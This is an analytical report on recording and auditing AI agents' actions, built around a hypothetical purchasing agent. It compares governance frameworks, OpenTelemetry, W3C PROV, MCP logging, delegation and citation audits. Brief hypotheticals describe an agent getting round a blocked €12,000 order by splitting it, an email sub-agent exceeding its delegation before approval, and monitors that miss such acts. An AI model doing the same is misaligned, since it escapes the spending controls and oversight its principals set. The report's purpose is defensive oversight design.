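Raza and colleagues' example of a Minimal Explanation Packet includes signatures from the agent and the "operator", but it has no field for the person who set the task or the person who approved the result.

### Catching the lapsed approval

Someone could discover B's lapsed approval before the order or in an audit months later. Of the measures Chan and colleagues propose, real-time monitoring has the best chance of catching it in time. Software checks the agent's actions, flags those that break a rule and can stop them. It does not need to store the actions it checks, just as a messaging filter can delete a harmful message without archiving the conversation.

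Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as limits on tools or spending. A monitor can also pause a large transaction until the vendor confirms that the user approved it. The rule "Order only from suppliers with a current approval" is clear enough to automate if the monitor has access to the company's supplier register. A monitor with access only to the agent's inputs and outputs would not flag an order to supplier B if they included a note calling B approved. The vendor usually runs the monitor and the company holds the register, so they would have to connect the two.

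A monitor can also combine information about several agents. For example, if A, B and C all used pricing agents, quotes that moved together might indicate collusion that would not be visible in the record of a single purchase.

Australia's guidance fits the lapsed approval best. DTA recommends that agencies replace outdated information in memory, set retention periods, and have rules for resolving contradictions between entries. An agency that did all this would probably have deleted the note about B or noticed that it conflicted with the register. DTA's monitoring criterion is even more relevant, because its examples include detecting stale memory and watching for changes in authorisations, which closely match what happened to B. However, the memory criterion is a "should", and the monitoring examples are things that monitoring "may" include, so an agency could miss the lapse and still claim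 to have followed the addendum.

In Singapore's framework, the log covers an agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all its components, including memory, so an auditor could find the note afterwards. IMDA also recommends testing whether agents follow policy. Such tests would expose the problem before deployment if they included a supplier whose approval had expired.

The Minimal Explanation Packet would contain a reference to the note and the note's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the note. A matching hash would prove that the referenced note is the one the agent read. It would not show that the approval had lapsed, since an unaltered note can be out of date. Booth and colleagues want to track where prompts and data come from and use that information when deciding what an agent may do. Such a system could refuse to rely on an old memory entry when a register exists,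 but for now this is only an aim of the project.

### Bringing out the tax assumption

The tax assumption is harder to catch, because no document contains it and no rule forbids it. Raza and colleagues at least provide a category for it. Their taxonomy sorts transparency along five axes:

- What to make visible: the agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, policies (rules that constrain it) and outcomes.
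- Why: faithfulness to what the system actually did, usefulness to the reader, compliance, robustness, equity between groups, and auditability.
- How: reasoning and plans that the agent writes as it works, explanations produced afterwards, study of the model's internals, operational records such as signed logs, and ways for people to question a result.
- When: at the design stage, during the run, or after the outcome.
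- For whom: end users, developers, auditors, regulators and affected third parties.

Under this scheme, the tax assumption is a belief because it is part of how the agent represents its situation. Raza and colleagues say that anything that can influence an agent's later behaviour should be observable to the people who need it. By that principle, the company should record the assumption and show it to the manager.

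The Minimal Explanation Packet is meant to put the taxonomy into practice. It contains a summary of the plan and rejected alternatives, references to the evidence, the tool calls, any guardrails triggered and disparities between groups, timestamped signatures, and an estimate of the energy used. For the monitor purchase, it would list suppliers A and C as rejected and refer to all three quotes.

Before the decision takes effect, software checks that the packet's signatures are present and its hashes match the trace. It then checks that the agent's actions match its plan to at least a threshold τ, and that any measured disparity between groups is within a tolerance ε. If a check fails, the software flags the decision, alerts a person and rolls the decision back. Rollback has limits for agents that deal with outsiders, because the company can cancel an order but cannot unsend the email to B.

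The monitor purchase would very likely pass the gate, because the files are unaltered, the agent did what it planned to do, and ordering monitors involves no disparity between groups. The gate tests whether the record is consistent with itself, so it can miss a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole record.

The packet may not even contain the assumption. In their worked example, Raza and colleagues define the packet as goals, plans, tool calls, policies and outcomes, which leaves out beliefs and memory. A more detailed list of requirements includes beliefs, but represents them by hashes and references to retrieved documents, and the agent retrieved nothing about tax. The sample packet records the energy used (0.0034 kilowatt-hours) but has no field for assumptions. The assumption is most likely to appear in the summary of the decision, which should include the intent the agent inferred.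 If the summary read "40 monitors for under €8,000 before tax", an attentive manager might notice the last two words. Raza and colleagues have not tested the packet on a deployed system or with users, so nobody knows how often this would work.

The agent card has a similar feature that may be more useful. Chan and colleagues suggest recording both the goal the user specified and the goal the system appears to be pursuing. For the monitors, the card would show "under €8,000" beside "under €8,000 before tax", making the difference easy to see. But somebody has to infer the second goal from the agent's behaviour, and Chan and colleagues do not explain how.

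Singapore's IMDA lists misinterpreting a user's intent among the risks of agents' planning, so a company that followed its framework would at least look for this problem. DTA requires agencies to explain how their agents reach decisions and suggests recording the model's written reasoning. This would help if the agent had written that it assumed the budget excluded tax, but not if it had simply compared €7,560 with €8,000.

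Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but their project is mainly about identity and permission. A permission to spend up to €8,000 would have the same ambiguity as the employee's request, unless whoever issued it had to specify the tax treatment.

| Framework | Tax assumption | Lapsed approval | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Perhaps, if the card shows both goals | Before the order, if the monitor can read the supplier register | The card names the people involved, not who answers for the order |
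| Singapore | Perhaps, if tests or the approval request cover it | Afterwards, from the log | Yes, by assigned role |
| Australia | Perhaps, if the agent wrote it down | Probably, if the agency follows the advice on memory | Yes, by assigned role |
| Raza and colleagues | Only if the summary is precise | Afterwards, if someone checks the register | Only the operator |
| NIST's identity project | No | Perhaps, if it tracks the source of the note | Yes, if the project meets its aims |

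The results are best for identifying the person responsible, because companies have assigned responsibility and controlled access for decades and can extend the same methods to agents. Checking the approval requires a link to a second source, which several frameworks recommend in some form. The only sources for the tax treatment are the employee and perhaps a company policy, and the agent consulted neither.

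### Deciding how much to collect

A company could try to avoid these gaps by recording everything, but Chan and colleagues give the fullest account of why it might not want to. Activity logs can range from brief summaries or samples to a complete record of an agent's behaviour, including its tool calls, memory and internal reasoning. A fuller log is more informative, but it costs more to store, takes more expertise to analyse and intrudes further on people's privacy. As agents take over more of a person's work, their logs reveal more about that person. A log of the monitor purchase reveals little about the employee, but an equally detailed log of an agent that handles the employee's email would reveal a great deal.

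Chan and colleagues would let the amount of information rise with the risk of the activity. They also separate what a company collects from what each reader can see. A reader's access can be limited to statistics, records with the names removed, or records that identify people. It can also cover all records, only those that match an approved search, or a specific record requested for a compelling reason. The company's head of procurement might see how many orders relied on lapsed approvals, while an auditor investigating the monitor purchase sees the record of that run, including names. These limits ease the trade-off but don't remove it, because the company still holds the full log, which someone could steal or misuse.

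Some harms also appear long after a run ends, which is a reason to keep logs after the agent is retired. But vendors compete partly on privacy, and when Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud providers already offered business customers a service without logs, subject to real-time monitoring for abuse. A company that chose this for its purchasing agent would keep its prices out of the vendor's logs, but would have to log the runs itself to be able to reconstruct them. Tool providers also hold some of the evidence. The supplier database's log would record what the agent requested, and the vendor's log would record what the agent did with the answer.

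### Getting companies to comply

Singapore and Australia mostly leave organisations to check themselves, while Chan and colleagues look for outside pressure. Firms whose services agents need could refuse requests from agents without an identifier. For example, a seller could require one before accepting an order, or a bank before moving money. Computing providers could also ask customers that run agents on a very large scale to prove they have visibility measures in place.

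An agent might get round such a refusal by using B's website as a human would. And if the important services accepted only agents from a few certified vendors, customers would have to use those vendors, even if the vendors mishandled their data. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest voluntary standards with free, open-source tools for adding identifiers. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Courts and regulators could also take compliance into account when deciding a company's liability, which would give companies a reason to comply without shutting anyone out.

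### Flexible guidance or fixed fields

The main argument for flexible guidance is that nobody yet knows which records are worth keeping. Agents also differ too much for one list of required records to suit them all. A coding agent has no suppliers to record, and the measure of group disparity in the Minimal Explanation Packet doesn't apply to a monitor order. Staff who must fill in irrelevant fields soon do so without thinking. Chan and colleagues add that voluntary standards let companies experiment and that the results can inform later law. IMDA calls its framework a living document and has already revised it, whereas a list of fields set in law would be slower to change.

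Fixed fields are useful because people and software can see when one is empty. Under flexible guidance, a company can assign an accountable owner, test its agent and log its tool calls without ever recording an assumption, because nobody has to confirm that there were none. Fixed fields also let an auditor compare runs from different vendors and link the records when one agent calls another. They make automatic checks possible, even if the checks in the Minimal Explanation Packet are the wrong ones for this purchase.

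A general "assumptions" field would not solve the problem, however. The agent would have to fill it in, and the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually gave no sign of noticing what a question left out. A blank field could mean that the agent made no assumptions or that it made some without noticing.

Task-specific fields are more promising. For each purchase, a company could require a record of the budget's tax treatment and who confirmed it, the register's expiry date for the supplier's approval, and the name of the person who approved the order. This is more rigid than the guidance from Singapore or Australia, but it applies only to purchasing, so the company can use other fields for its other agents. Software can copy the expiry date from the register and the approver's name from the login system. The tax field would need a reference to a company policy or to the employee's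 answer. If the order system had rejected orders without that reference, the agent would have had to ask the employee before buying the monitors.

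## Recording actions, tools and authority

Fields such as the budget's tax treatment belong in a larger record that has an entry for every step of the run. The surrounding software should write each entry as the step happens, because an account given afterwards is only the agent's own report of what it did. EU law lets the company choose which fields to record for a purchasing agent.

### The minimum fields

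An investigator would struggle if any of the fields below were missing. The entries describe the order to supplier B, which the agent placed as an eighth step after the manager approved the summary.

| Field | Entry for the order | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run | R-1127 | Which other steps belong to the same task |
| Step | 8 | Which action this entry describes |
| Parent step | 1, the employee's task | What started the action |
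| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:32:07 to 14:32:09 UTC | Whether the order came after the approval |
| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent 3.2, with the exact model version | Whether a new version changed the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions in force | Instruction file, version 14 | What the company had told the agent to do |
| Tool | `create_order`, version 2 | Which system carried out the action |
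| Inputs | Supplier B, 40 monitors, €189 each | What the agent asked for |
| Result | Order 58213 accepted, total €7,560 | What the agent got |
| Error | None | Whether the action failed |
| Permission decision | Allowed: a manager has approved this order, as rule P-6 requires above €1,000 | Why the system let the action through |
| Approver | The manager's name, 14:31:40, with a copy of the summary | Who said yes, and to what |

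The company can store each version of the instructions once and record its version number in each entry instead of copying the full text. The error field should contain the word "none" when nothing went wrong, because a blank is ambiguous. OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project for monitoring software, similarly notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

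The permission decision and the approver need separate log fields because many actions have no approver. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, lets its agent close about 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer must sign off before the agent acts. The log entry for a password reset should include the rule that allowed it and a note that no engineer approved it.

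The record should also include refused actions. Suppose the order system blocked a €12,000 order because it exceeded the manager's limit, and the agent then placed two €6,000 orders. A log of only accepted orders would show two ordinary purchases but not the blocked attempt that preceded them.

IMDA advises companies to enforce approvals through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. An order system that requires a manager's login before it acts also produces a reliable entry for the approver field.

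The entry for the order records the price and the supplier's name accurately, so neither of the run's two mistakes is visible in it. But an investigator can use the run number to find step 3, where the record should contain the note about B exactly as the agent read it.

### Nested steps in OpenTelemetry

Many companies already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, so it is a natural starting point for recording agents. Its basic unit is the span, a step with a name, a start time, an end time and labelled details called attributes. Each span has the identifier of the trace, which is the record of the whole run, and every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, so software can arrange the run as a tree.

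OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies standard names for the steps and attributes of an agent's run. With most of the model calls left out, the monitor purchase would look like this:

- `invoke_agent`: the purchasing agent works on the task
  - `execute_tool`: read the quotes from A, B and C
  - `retrieval`: search memory for notes on the suppliers
  - `chat`: the model compares the suppliers and picks B
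  - `invoke_agent`: the email sub-agent contacts B
    - `chat`: the model drafts the message
    - `execute_tool`: send the email
  - `execute_tool`: place the order

The tree gives the order and duration of the steps and shows that the sub-agent sent the email. It has no separate entry for the tax assumption, because the agent made that assumption inside a model call. It also has no entry for the manager's approval. The spring 2026 version of the conventions has no standard operation for approvals, and its agent tables list no field for an approver, a permission decision or a principal. A company can add its own attributes for these, but another firm's software won't be able to interpret them.

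By default, traces also omit the full text of prompts, tool calls and tool results. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, software records this text only when somebody opts in. The agent conventions treat system instructions the same way. This default is sensible for a monitoring tool because the text often contains personal or confidential information. For the monitor purchase, however, the default trace would show that the agent searched its memory and how long the search took, but not the note that described B as approved.

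Monitoring teams often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to find out why an agent has become slow, but an auditor who asks about a specific order needs the trace of the run that placed it. A company that wants an audit trail should therefore keep the trace of every run that places an order and turn on content recording for those runs.

Nesting shows which step started another, but not which step depended on another. If the company added a span for the manager's approval, that span would sit beside the order's span in the tree, because the purchasing agent started both. OpenTelemetry also lets software link spans explicitly, and a link from the order to the approval would show which approval the order relied on.

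### The state of the agent conventions

OpenTelemetry's agent conventions still have the status "Development", which means they can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. Release 1.42.0 then moved all the generative-AI conventions to a separate repository, as Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June. The new repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Fngi's *Day 29｜展望* (2026) reports that the conventions were still in development on 8 October, and that the part on how several agents work together was among the least settled.

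These changes can create unnoticed gaps in a record. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software to keep producing the old format unless the user asks for the new one. The purchasing agent and its sub-agent could therefore use different names for the same attribute. Fngi warns that a dashboard filtering by one name may silently miss data recorded under the other. The company can guard against this by storing the conventions' version with each trace and regularly searching for a run it knows took place.

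Connecting each new agent framework to the conventions also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes a trial in which AI agents write much of the connecting code for engineers to review. Some vendors now do part of this work. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform in October as a public beta.

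OpenTelemetry is probably the best choice for a company that starts recording now, even though its attribute names are still unsettled. Its structure of spans and parents is stable, and renaming an attribute later is much easier than recovering a step that nobody recorded.

### Things, activities and responsible parties in W3C PROV

W3C's 2013 PROV model organises a record around relations instead of timed steps. These relations connect entities, activities and agents. Entities are things such as B's quote, the note in memory, the summary and the order. Activities, such as searching, approving and ordering, happen over time. Agents are the people, organisations or software that bear some responsibility for an activity, so PROV's "agent" is a much wider term than "AI agent" and includes the manager.

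Standard relations connect these items. An activity uses some entities and generates others, and it is associated with an agent, who may act on behalf of another agent. The order to B would come out as follows:

- The ordering activity used B's quote and the approved summary, and it generated order 58213.
- The ordering activity was associated with the purchasing agent, which acted on behalf of the employee, who acted on behalf of the company.
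- The approving activity used the summary and was associated with the manager.

This records the manager and the chain of people and organisations behind the purchasing agent, both of which the tree of spans leaves out.

Wang and colleagues draw on both PROV and OpenTelemetry in their scheme for AI agents. They divide a run into evidence units, such as documents, memory items and tool outputs, and execution units, such as tool calls and delegations. These correspond roughly to PROV's entities and activities.

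PROV is too general to serve as the whole record. It has no standard names for a model version, a tool error or a permission decision. It can represent that the sub-agent acted on behalf of the purchasing agent, but has no standard way to represent what the sub-agent was allowed to do. PROV is also only a data model, so other software has to record the run. A company can collect spans with OpenTelemetry and produce PROV relations from them for the runs an auditor wants to examine.

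### Choosing the level of detail

A company can record anything from one line per run to where a single number in a tool call came from. More detailed records can be used to answer more questions, but CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, warns in *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026) that a coding agent's full output is expensive to store and hard to understand.

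| Level | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | How many orders did the agent place last month? | Which suppliers did it consider? |
| Each agent in the run | Did a sub-agent start work before the manager approved the order? | What did the sub-agent do? |
| Each tool call, without content | Did the agent consult the supplier register? | What did its memory search return? |
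| Each tool call, with inputs and results | What did the note about B say? | Where did the agent get the price in the order? |
| Each input, with its source | Did the €189 come from B's current quote? | Why did the agent prefer B? |

OpenTelemetry's default settings give roughly the third level. Using that level for most steps and keeping full content only for actions that change something, such as sending an email or placing an order, would save money but could lose the reason for an action. In the monitor purchase, this rule would preserve the order but discard the text of the memory note, because searching the memory changed nothing. The company would then know that it had bought from B but not that an outdated note listed B as approved.

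It is better to decide how much detail to keep for each run as a whole than for each step. The software can hold all the details until the run ends, keep them if the agent spent money or wrote to someone outside the company, and otherwise reduce them to a summary. Recording the source of every input takes more work than the other levels of recording, because the software has to follow each value through the run. The company could record sources only for the few inputs that matter most in an order, such as the supplier, the price and the bank account.

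### What the Model Context Protocol records

An agent's tool calls often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software acts as a client, and a server provides access to each tool or group of tools. The client requests a list of the server's tools, sends a call with its inputs and receives the result. MCP defines the format of these messages but doesn't require the client or server to store them.

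In September 2026, Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* welcomed the latest release of MCP because it lets companies control centrally which agents can reach which systems. But the article criticized MCP for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging, which leaves companies unable to account for what their agents did.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called Logging, which the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, describes as log messages that a server sends to a client. For example, a supplier database might use it to report a slow query. Because the server controls which messages it sends, the feature was never an independent record of the agent's actions. In the latest specification, dated 28 July 2026, Logging is deprecated. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) advises developers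 to use OpenTelemetry or a program's ordinary error output instead. Under the project's new policy, deprecated features remain for at least twelve months.

The criticism goes too far on tracing, because the same specification documents how to carry OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers inside MCP messages. If the purchasing agent sends its trace identifier with a query, the supplier database can attach its own spans to the same tree. OpenTelemetry has also had conventions for MCP calls since release 1.39. However, a company can comply fully with MCP without using this common method and end up with no record at all.

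Dropping the Logging feature is defensible because a log inside MCP could cover only what passes through MCP. It would miss the model calls, the manager's approval and any tool the agent reaches another way. The company needs a record of the whole run in any case.

Several other changes in the July specification affect what that record should contain:

- MCP no longer has sessions, so there is no session number to show that two calls belong together. The company has to supply a run or trace identifier itself. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now issues a reference that the agent passes back as an ordinary input. Any log that includes inputs will capture it.
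- Clients should identify themselves with every request, but the specification does not make this mandatory. The identification also describes the client software and not the person it works for.
- If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again under a new request number. Suppose B's server had accepted the order just before the break. The log would show two unrelated requests, and B might deliver 80 monitors. An order reference that stays the same in both requests would let B's system reject the duplicate and let an auditor see what happened.
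- A server can answer a call by asking for more information, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. One order can thus appear as two calls, and the record should link them.

### Tying an action to a principal

A trace can show that the purchasing agent placed an order without showing on whose authority it acted. IMDA's advice on identity addresses this with four measures.

Each agent should have **a unique identity** that other systems can verify cryptographically. B's order system could then check that a request came from the company's purchasing agent and not from a program using its name. IMDA also wants each identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A central system should issue and track all identities, so that the company can spot anomalies and withdraw identities it no longer needs.

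**IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular user**, because the same agent can do both. On 12 November, the purchasing agent ordered monitors at an employee's request. That night it might reorder printer paper on its own under a standing rule. The log entries for the two orders could show the same agent, tool and supplier, although the employee is answerable only for the first.

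An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, normally for a limited time or a single session, and it should not be able to pass them on. Users should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, an employee with a €1,000 spending limit could ask for monitors worth €7,560, but only their manager could authorise the purchase.

When a person gives an agent authority, the company should record it clearly. The event record therefore needs two more fields, one for the principal and the agent's capacity, and one for the delegation the agent relied on.

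### The sub-agent's email

These extra fields matter most at step 6, where one agent hands work to another. A good record of the email to B's sales representative would include the following entries.

| Field | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Agent | Email agent 1.8, under its own identity |
| Parent step | 6, the purchasing agent's request to contact B |
| Time | 14:24:15 UTC |
| Acting for | The company, at the employee's request, through the purchasing agent |
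| Delegation | May ask supplier contacts about price, stock and delivery until the run ends |
| Inputs | The recipient and the full text of the message |
| Permission decision | Allowed: the recipient is on the company's contact list |
| Approver | None required |

The email agent sent the email seven minutes before the manager approved the order, and no human had authorised that particular message. If the email told B that the company would take 40 monitors, the agent exceeded its delegation, which covered only questions. The mail system let the message through because its rule checked the recipient but not the content. An investigator can detect that the agent exceeded its delegation by comparing the delegation with the email's text, if the record contains both.

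The outcome would have been worse if the purchasing agent had lent the email agent its own credentials. The mail system would have recorded the purchasing agent as the sender, and the email agent would have gained the power to place orders. This is why IMDA advises against transferable permissions. The purchasing agent should request a new, narrower permission for the email agent, and the system that issues it can record the delegation at the same time.

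### Where identity systems fail

IMDA acknowledges that current systems do not handle agent identity robustly. Most grant fixed permissions in advance, while an agent's needs change during a run. They also usually treat each login as belonging to one person, which is often untrue of agents.

Suppose an agent serves several employees. One asks for monitors, a colleague with a much lower spending limit asks for keyboards, and the agent combines both requests into one order to get a discount. If the agent may use the higher limit for the whole order, the colleague is in effect using someone else's authority. If the lower limit applies, the system blocks a legitimate purchase. Whichever limit applies, a record with room for only one principal will be wrong about part of the order.

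Memory causes a similar problem that is harder to see. The agent might read a confidential quote for one user and use it a week later while working for another user who has no right to see it. Each login would be valid, and each run would be recorded under the correct user.

Chains of sub-agents can make it impossible to trace an action back to the user. The email agent might call a translation agent, which calls another agent to look up technical terms. If each agent records only its immediate caller, the last log entry identifies only the translation agent, and an investigator needs logs from every agent in the chain to trace the request back to the employee. A single missing log prevents this. These limited records also make permissions difficult to cancel, because the company may not know which agents further down the chain still hold them. The Australian Government's addendum on agents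 suggests audit logs for data exchanged between agents but does not require agencies to include them.

There are partial solutions. IMDA points to company identity systems that now cover agents and to the use within MCP of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access. An extension to OAuth lets a digital pass name the user and the agent acting for them, followed by any earlier agents in the delegation chain. However, the system that receives the pass must base its decision only on the user and the current agent. An auditor can therefore inspect the chain, but the system can't use it to block an action when an agent in the middle had no authority to delegate.

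A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping its arrangements simple. Each run should serve one user, and the software should copy that user's identity and the run number into every delegation. Sub-agents that can spend money or write to outsiders should not be able to create further agents.

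## Linking claims and actions to evidence and assumptions

A complete log of the monitor purchase would contain the three quotes, the memory note about supplier B and the order, but it would not show whether the quotes and the note justified the order. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on research agents, argues that a log of actions is not enough and that every key claim should link to the specific evidence for it. It also argues that these links should preserve contradictions between sources and be easy to check.

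### Nine relations between steps and materials

Wang and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for such links. They use the term execution provenance for a graph whose nodes are all the materials and steps in a run, and which shows how they connect. Logs often put a tool call and its result in one entry. The graph separates them because a reviewer can compare the result with a claim, while the call is only an event.

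The connections are of nine kinds, in four families that differ in how someone establishes them.

| Family and how to establish it | Relation | Meaning | In the monitor purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support: read both contents | Support | An item gives reason to believe a claim or to take a step | B's quote supports the claim that 40 monitors cost €7,560 before tax |
| | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true of the same time | The supplier register contradicts the claim that B is approved on 12 November |
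| | Invalidate | Later, authoritative information ends an item's use as a reason | The register's entry about the lapse invalidates the older note |
| Content derivation: see whether one content came from the other | Derive | An item transforms or copies another's content | The €189 in the order comes from B's quote |
| Causal dependence: ask what would have happened otherwise | Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | The manager's approval caused the order |
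| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | Without the note, the agent might have compared the suppliers differently |
| Procedural dependence: read the log | Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The model received the quotes and the note |
| | Generate | A step produced an item | The sub-agent produced the email to B |
| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected note about B would replace the old one |

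W3C's PROV model has no counterpart to Support or Contradict because it covers how items came about, not how their contents compare. Wang and colleagues also leave out "came before" as a relation, because timestamps already give the order of events and order alone proves little. For example, the email to B went out seven minutes before the manager's approval, but that doesn't show that it affected the manager.

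Software can log the procedural relations directly, but depend-on relations must always be inferred. Support relations require a judgement by a person or a model, who must first decide how strong a reason has to be to count as support. If a company doesn't set that threshold, two reviewers may draw different graphs of the same run.

### The graph of the monitor purchase

The employee's request triggered the search for quotes and the search of memory. The step that compared the suppliers used the request, the three quotes and the note, and generated the claims that B is approved and that B's offer is within budget. The first claim derives from the note, and the second from B's quote and the request. The manager's summary derives from the choice of B, and the manager's approval triggered the order.

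Suppose the supplier register shows that B's approval ended on 30 September, six weeks before the agent read the note that describes B as approved. Wang and colleagues test for support by asking whether an item, if true, gives more reason to believe the claim. The note passes this test, so it supports the claim that B is approved until something invalidates it. The register entry invalidates the note because the entry is more authoritative and more recent, and shows that a condition behind the note no longer holds. The note was therefore no longer a valid reason to buy from B when the agent read it.

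If the agent would have chosen another supplier without the note, the note influenced the choice of B without validly supporting it. Wang and colleagues point out that a false memory item can also cause an action while supporting nothing, for example by prompting a step that its content doesn't justify. The agent, by contrast, read the note about B correctly and drew the obvious conclusion. The company therefore needs to maintain the agent's memory better, and a better model would not have helped much unless it had checked the register.

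Wang and colleagues derive a smaller graph from the full one and call it evidence tracing. It keeps only the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links. It also adds a candidate link wherever content could have passed from an item to a claim but nobody has judged whether the item supports the claim. In the monitor example, a candidate link would run from the note to the manager's summary, giving an auditor a place to start.

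A reader can use the smaller graph to check whether the evidence justified choosing B, but not whether the agent contacted B too early, because runs with different steps can produce the same evidence graph.

The scheme is still more of a vocabulary than a proven method. None of the benchmarks catalogued by Wang and colleagues includes correct answers for more than two of the nine relations, so none can measure how well a tool reconstructs the whole graph.

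### Checking citations claim by claim

Most research on evidence studies the Support relation, particularly citations. To check citations, a reviewer splits a text into single claims, decides which of them need a source, opens the cited source and judges whether it backs the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The note about B exists and supports the claim that B is approved, but it is inadequate for placing an order because it is out of date.

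Wang and colleagues treat a citation as the agent's assertion that a source supports a claim, and they record a reviewer's judgement of that support as a separate link. They call it a citation error when the agent cites a source that doesn't support the claim, and an attribution gap when the agent doesn't cite a source that does. Until somebody compares the citation with the reviewer's judgement, it only records what the agent declared. If the purchasing agent attached the quote from B to its statement that B is an approved supplier, the statement would look sourced, but the quote wouldn't show that B is approved.

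SourceCheckup (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the sources models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieved documents first.

Newer audits of research agents also find citations that don't support the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130. Software extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. A judge model then assessed whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of the claims passed the factual check.

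Citations were worse when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 for two of the models, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Newer models have since overtaken both, and two models are too few to establish a general rule. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge an agent's work by the length of its source list.

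The pass rates also reflect strict scoring. The judge model failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page lacked the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model could fail on a sentence that the citation was not meant to support. Other methods produce much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. A company that wants to know how reliable its agent's citations are will have to check a sample of them.

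### Where unsupported claims enter

When several agents share the work, a claim can become separated from its evidence as it passes between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traces such errors in three open-source research systems, in which some agents search and take notes and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. In an evaluation using 20 research questions and a judge model, 59% of the claims in final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q had adequate citations, compared with 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit.

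For each faulty sentence, the judge model compared an agent's output with what that agent had received, and worked backwards until it found where the fault began. It sorted the faults into four types:

- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on material that arrived without a source.
- **Uncited output:** the agent had a source but left it out.
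- **Insufficient citations:** the agent cited some of the sources it needed but not all.

In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, although 31% of its sentences contained mistakes, compared with 71% for the agent that wrote the research notes. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest involved citations. Agents that summarized one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than most of the others.

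The judge model's labels matched human annotators' labels for 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages are approximate. The pattern is still relevant to the monitor purchase, because the summary the manager read came at the end of a similar chain. Under the four types, the bare mention of "supplier B" as a suitable choice would count as uncited output.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple remedies on AI-Q with 50 questions. They gave the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes, or told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of adequately cited claims from about 65% to about 70%. The standard errors are three to four points, so chance may explain part of the gain. Still, both changes take little effort, and the purchasing agent could adopt the first by copying the price directly from the quote and the approval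 date directly from the register into the summary.

### Comparing what the agent settled with what the trace supports

Checking citations cannot reveal an assumption that the agent never wrote down. When Wen and colleagues removed all the key details from questions, citations stayed about as accurate, but the answers scored 26–65% lower on meeting the original need, depending on the agent and the benchmark.

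Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, start from the task instead of the answer. Their method has five stages:

1. A model splits the task into requirements that someone can check separately.
2. For each step, the model infers from the agent's next action whether the agent treats a requirement as settled.
3. The model looks for evidence that the requirement is settled. Internal evidence comes from the agent's own text and the inputs it writes for tools. External evidence comes from tool results and other feedback.
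4. Software discards any finding that does not point to a suitable entry in the trace.
5. Fixed rules turn the three yes-or-no findings into one of eight labels.

| Agent treats it as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | No |
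| No | No | No | Genuine gap | No |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Yes |

For the monitor purchase, the method would probably begin with two requirements: 40 monitors and a total under €8,000. When the agent picks B, it treats the budget requirement as settled. B's quote is external evidence that the requirement is met, because 40 monitors at €189 cost €7,560. If the agent also wrote out the sum, that is internal evidence too, and the label is "fully grounded". The method misses the tax error because the requirement has the same ambiguity as the employee's request.

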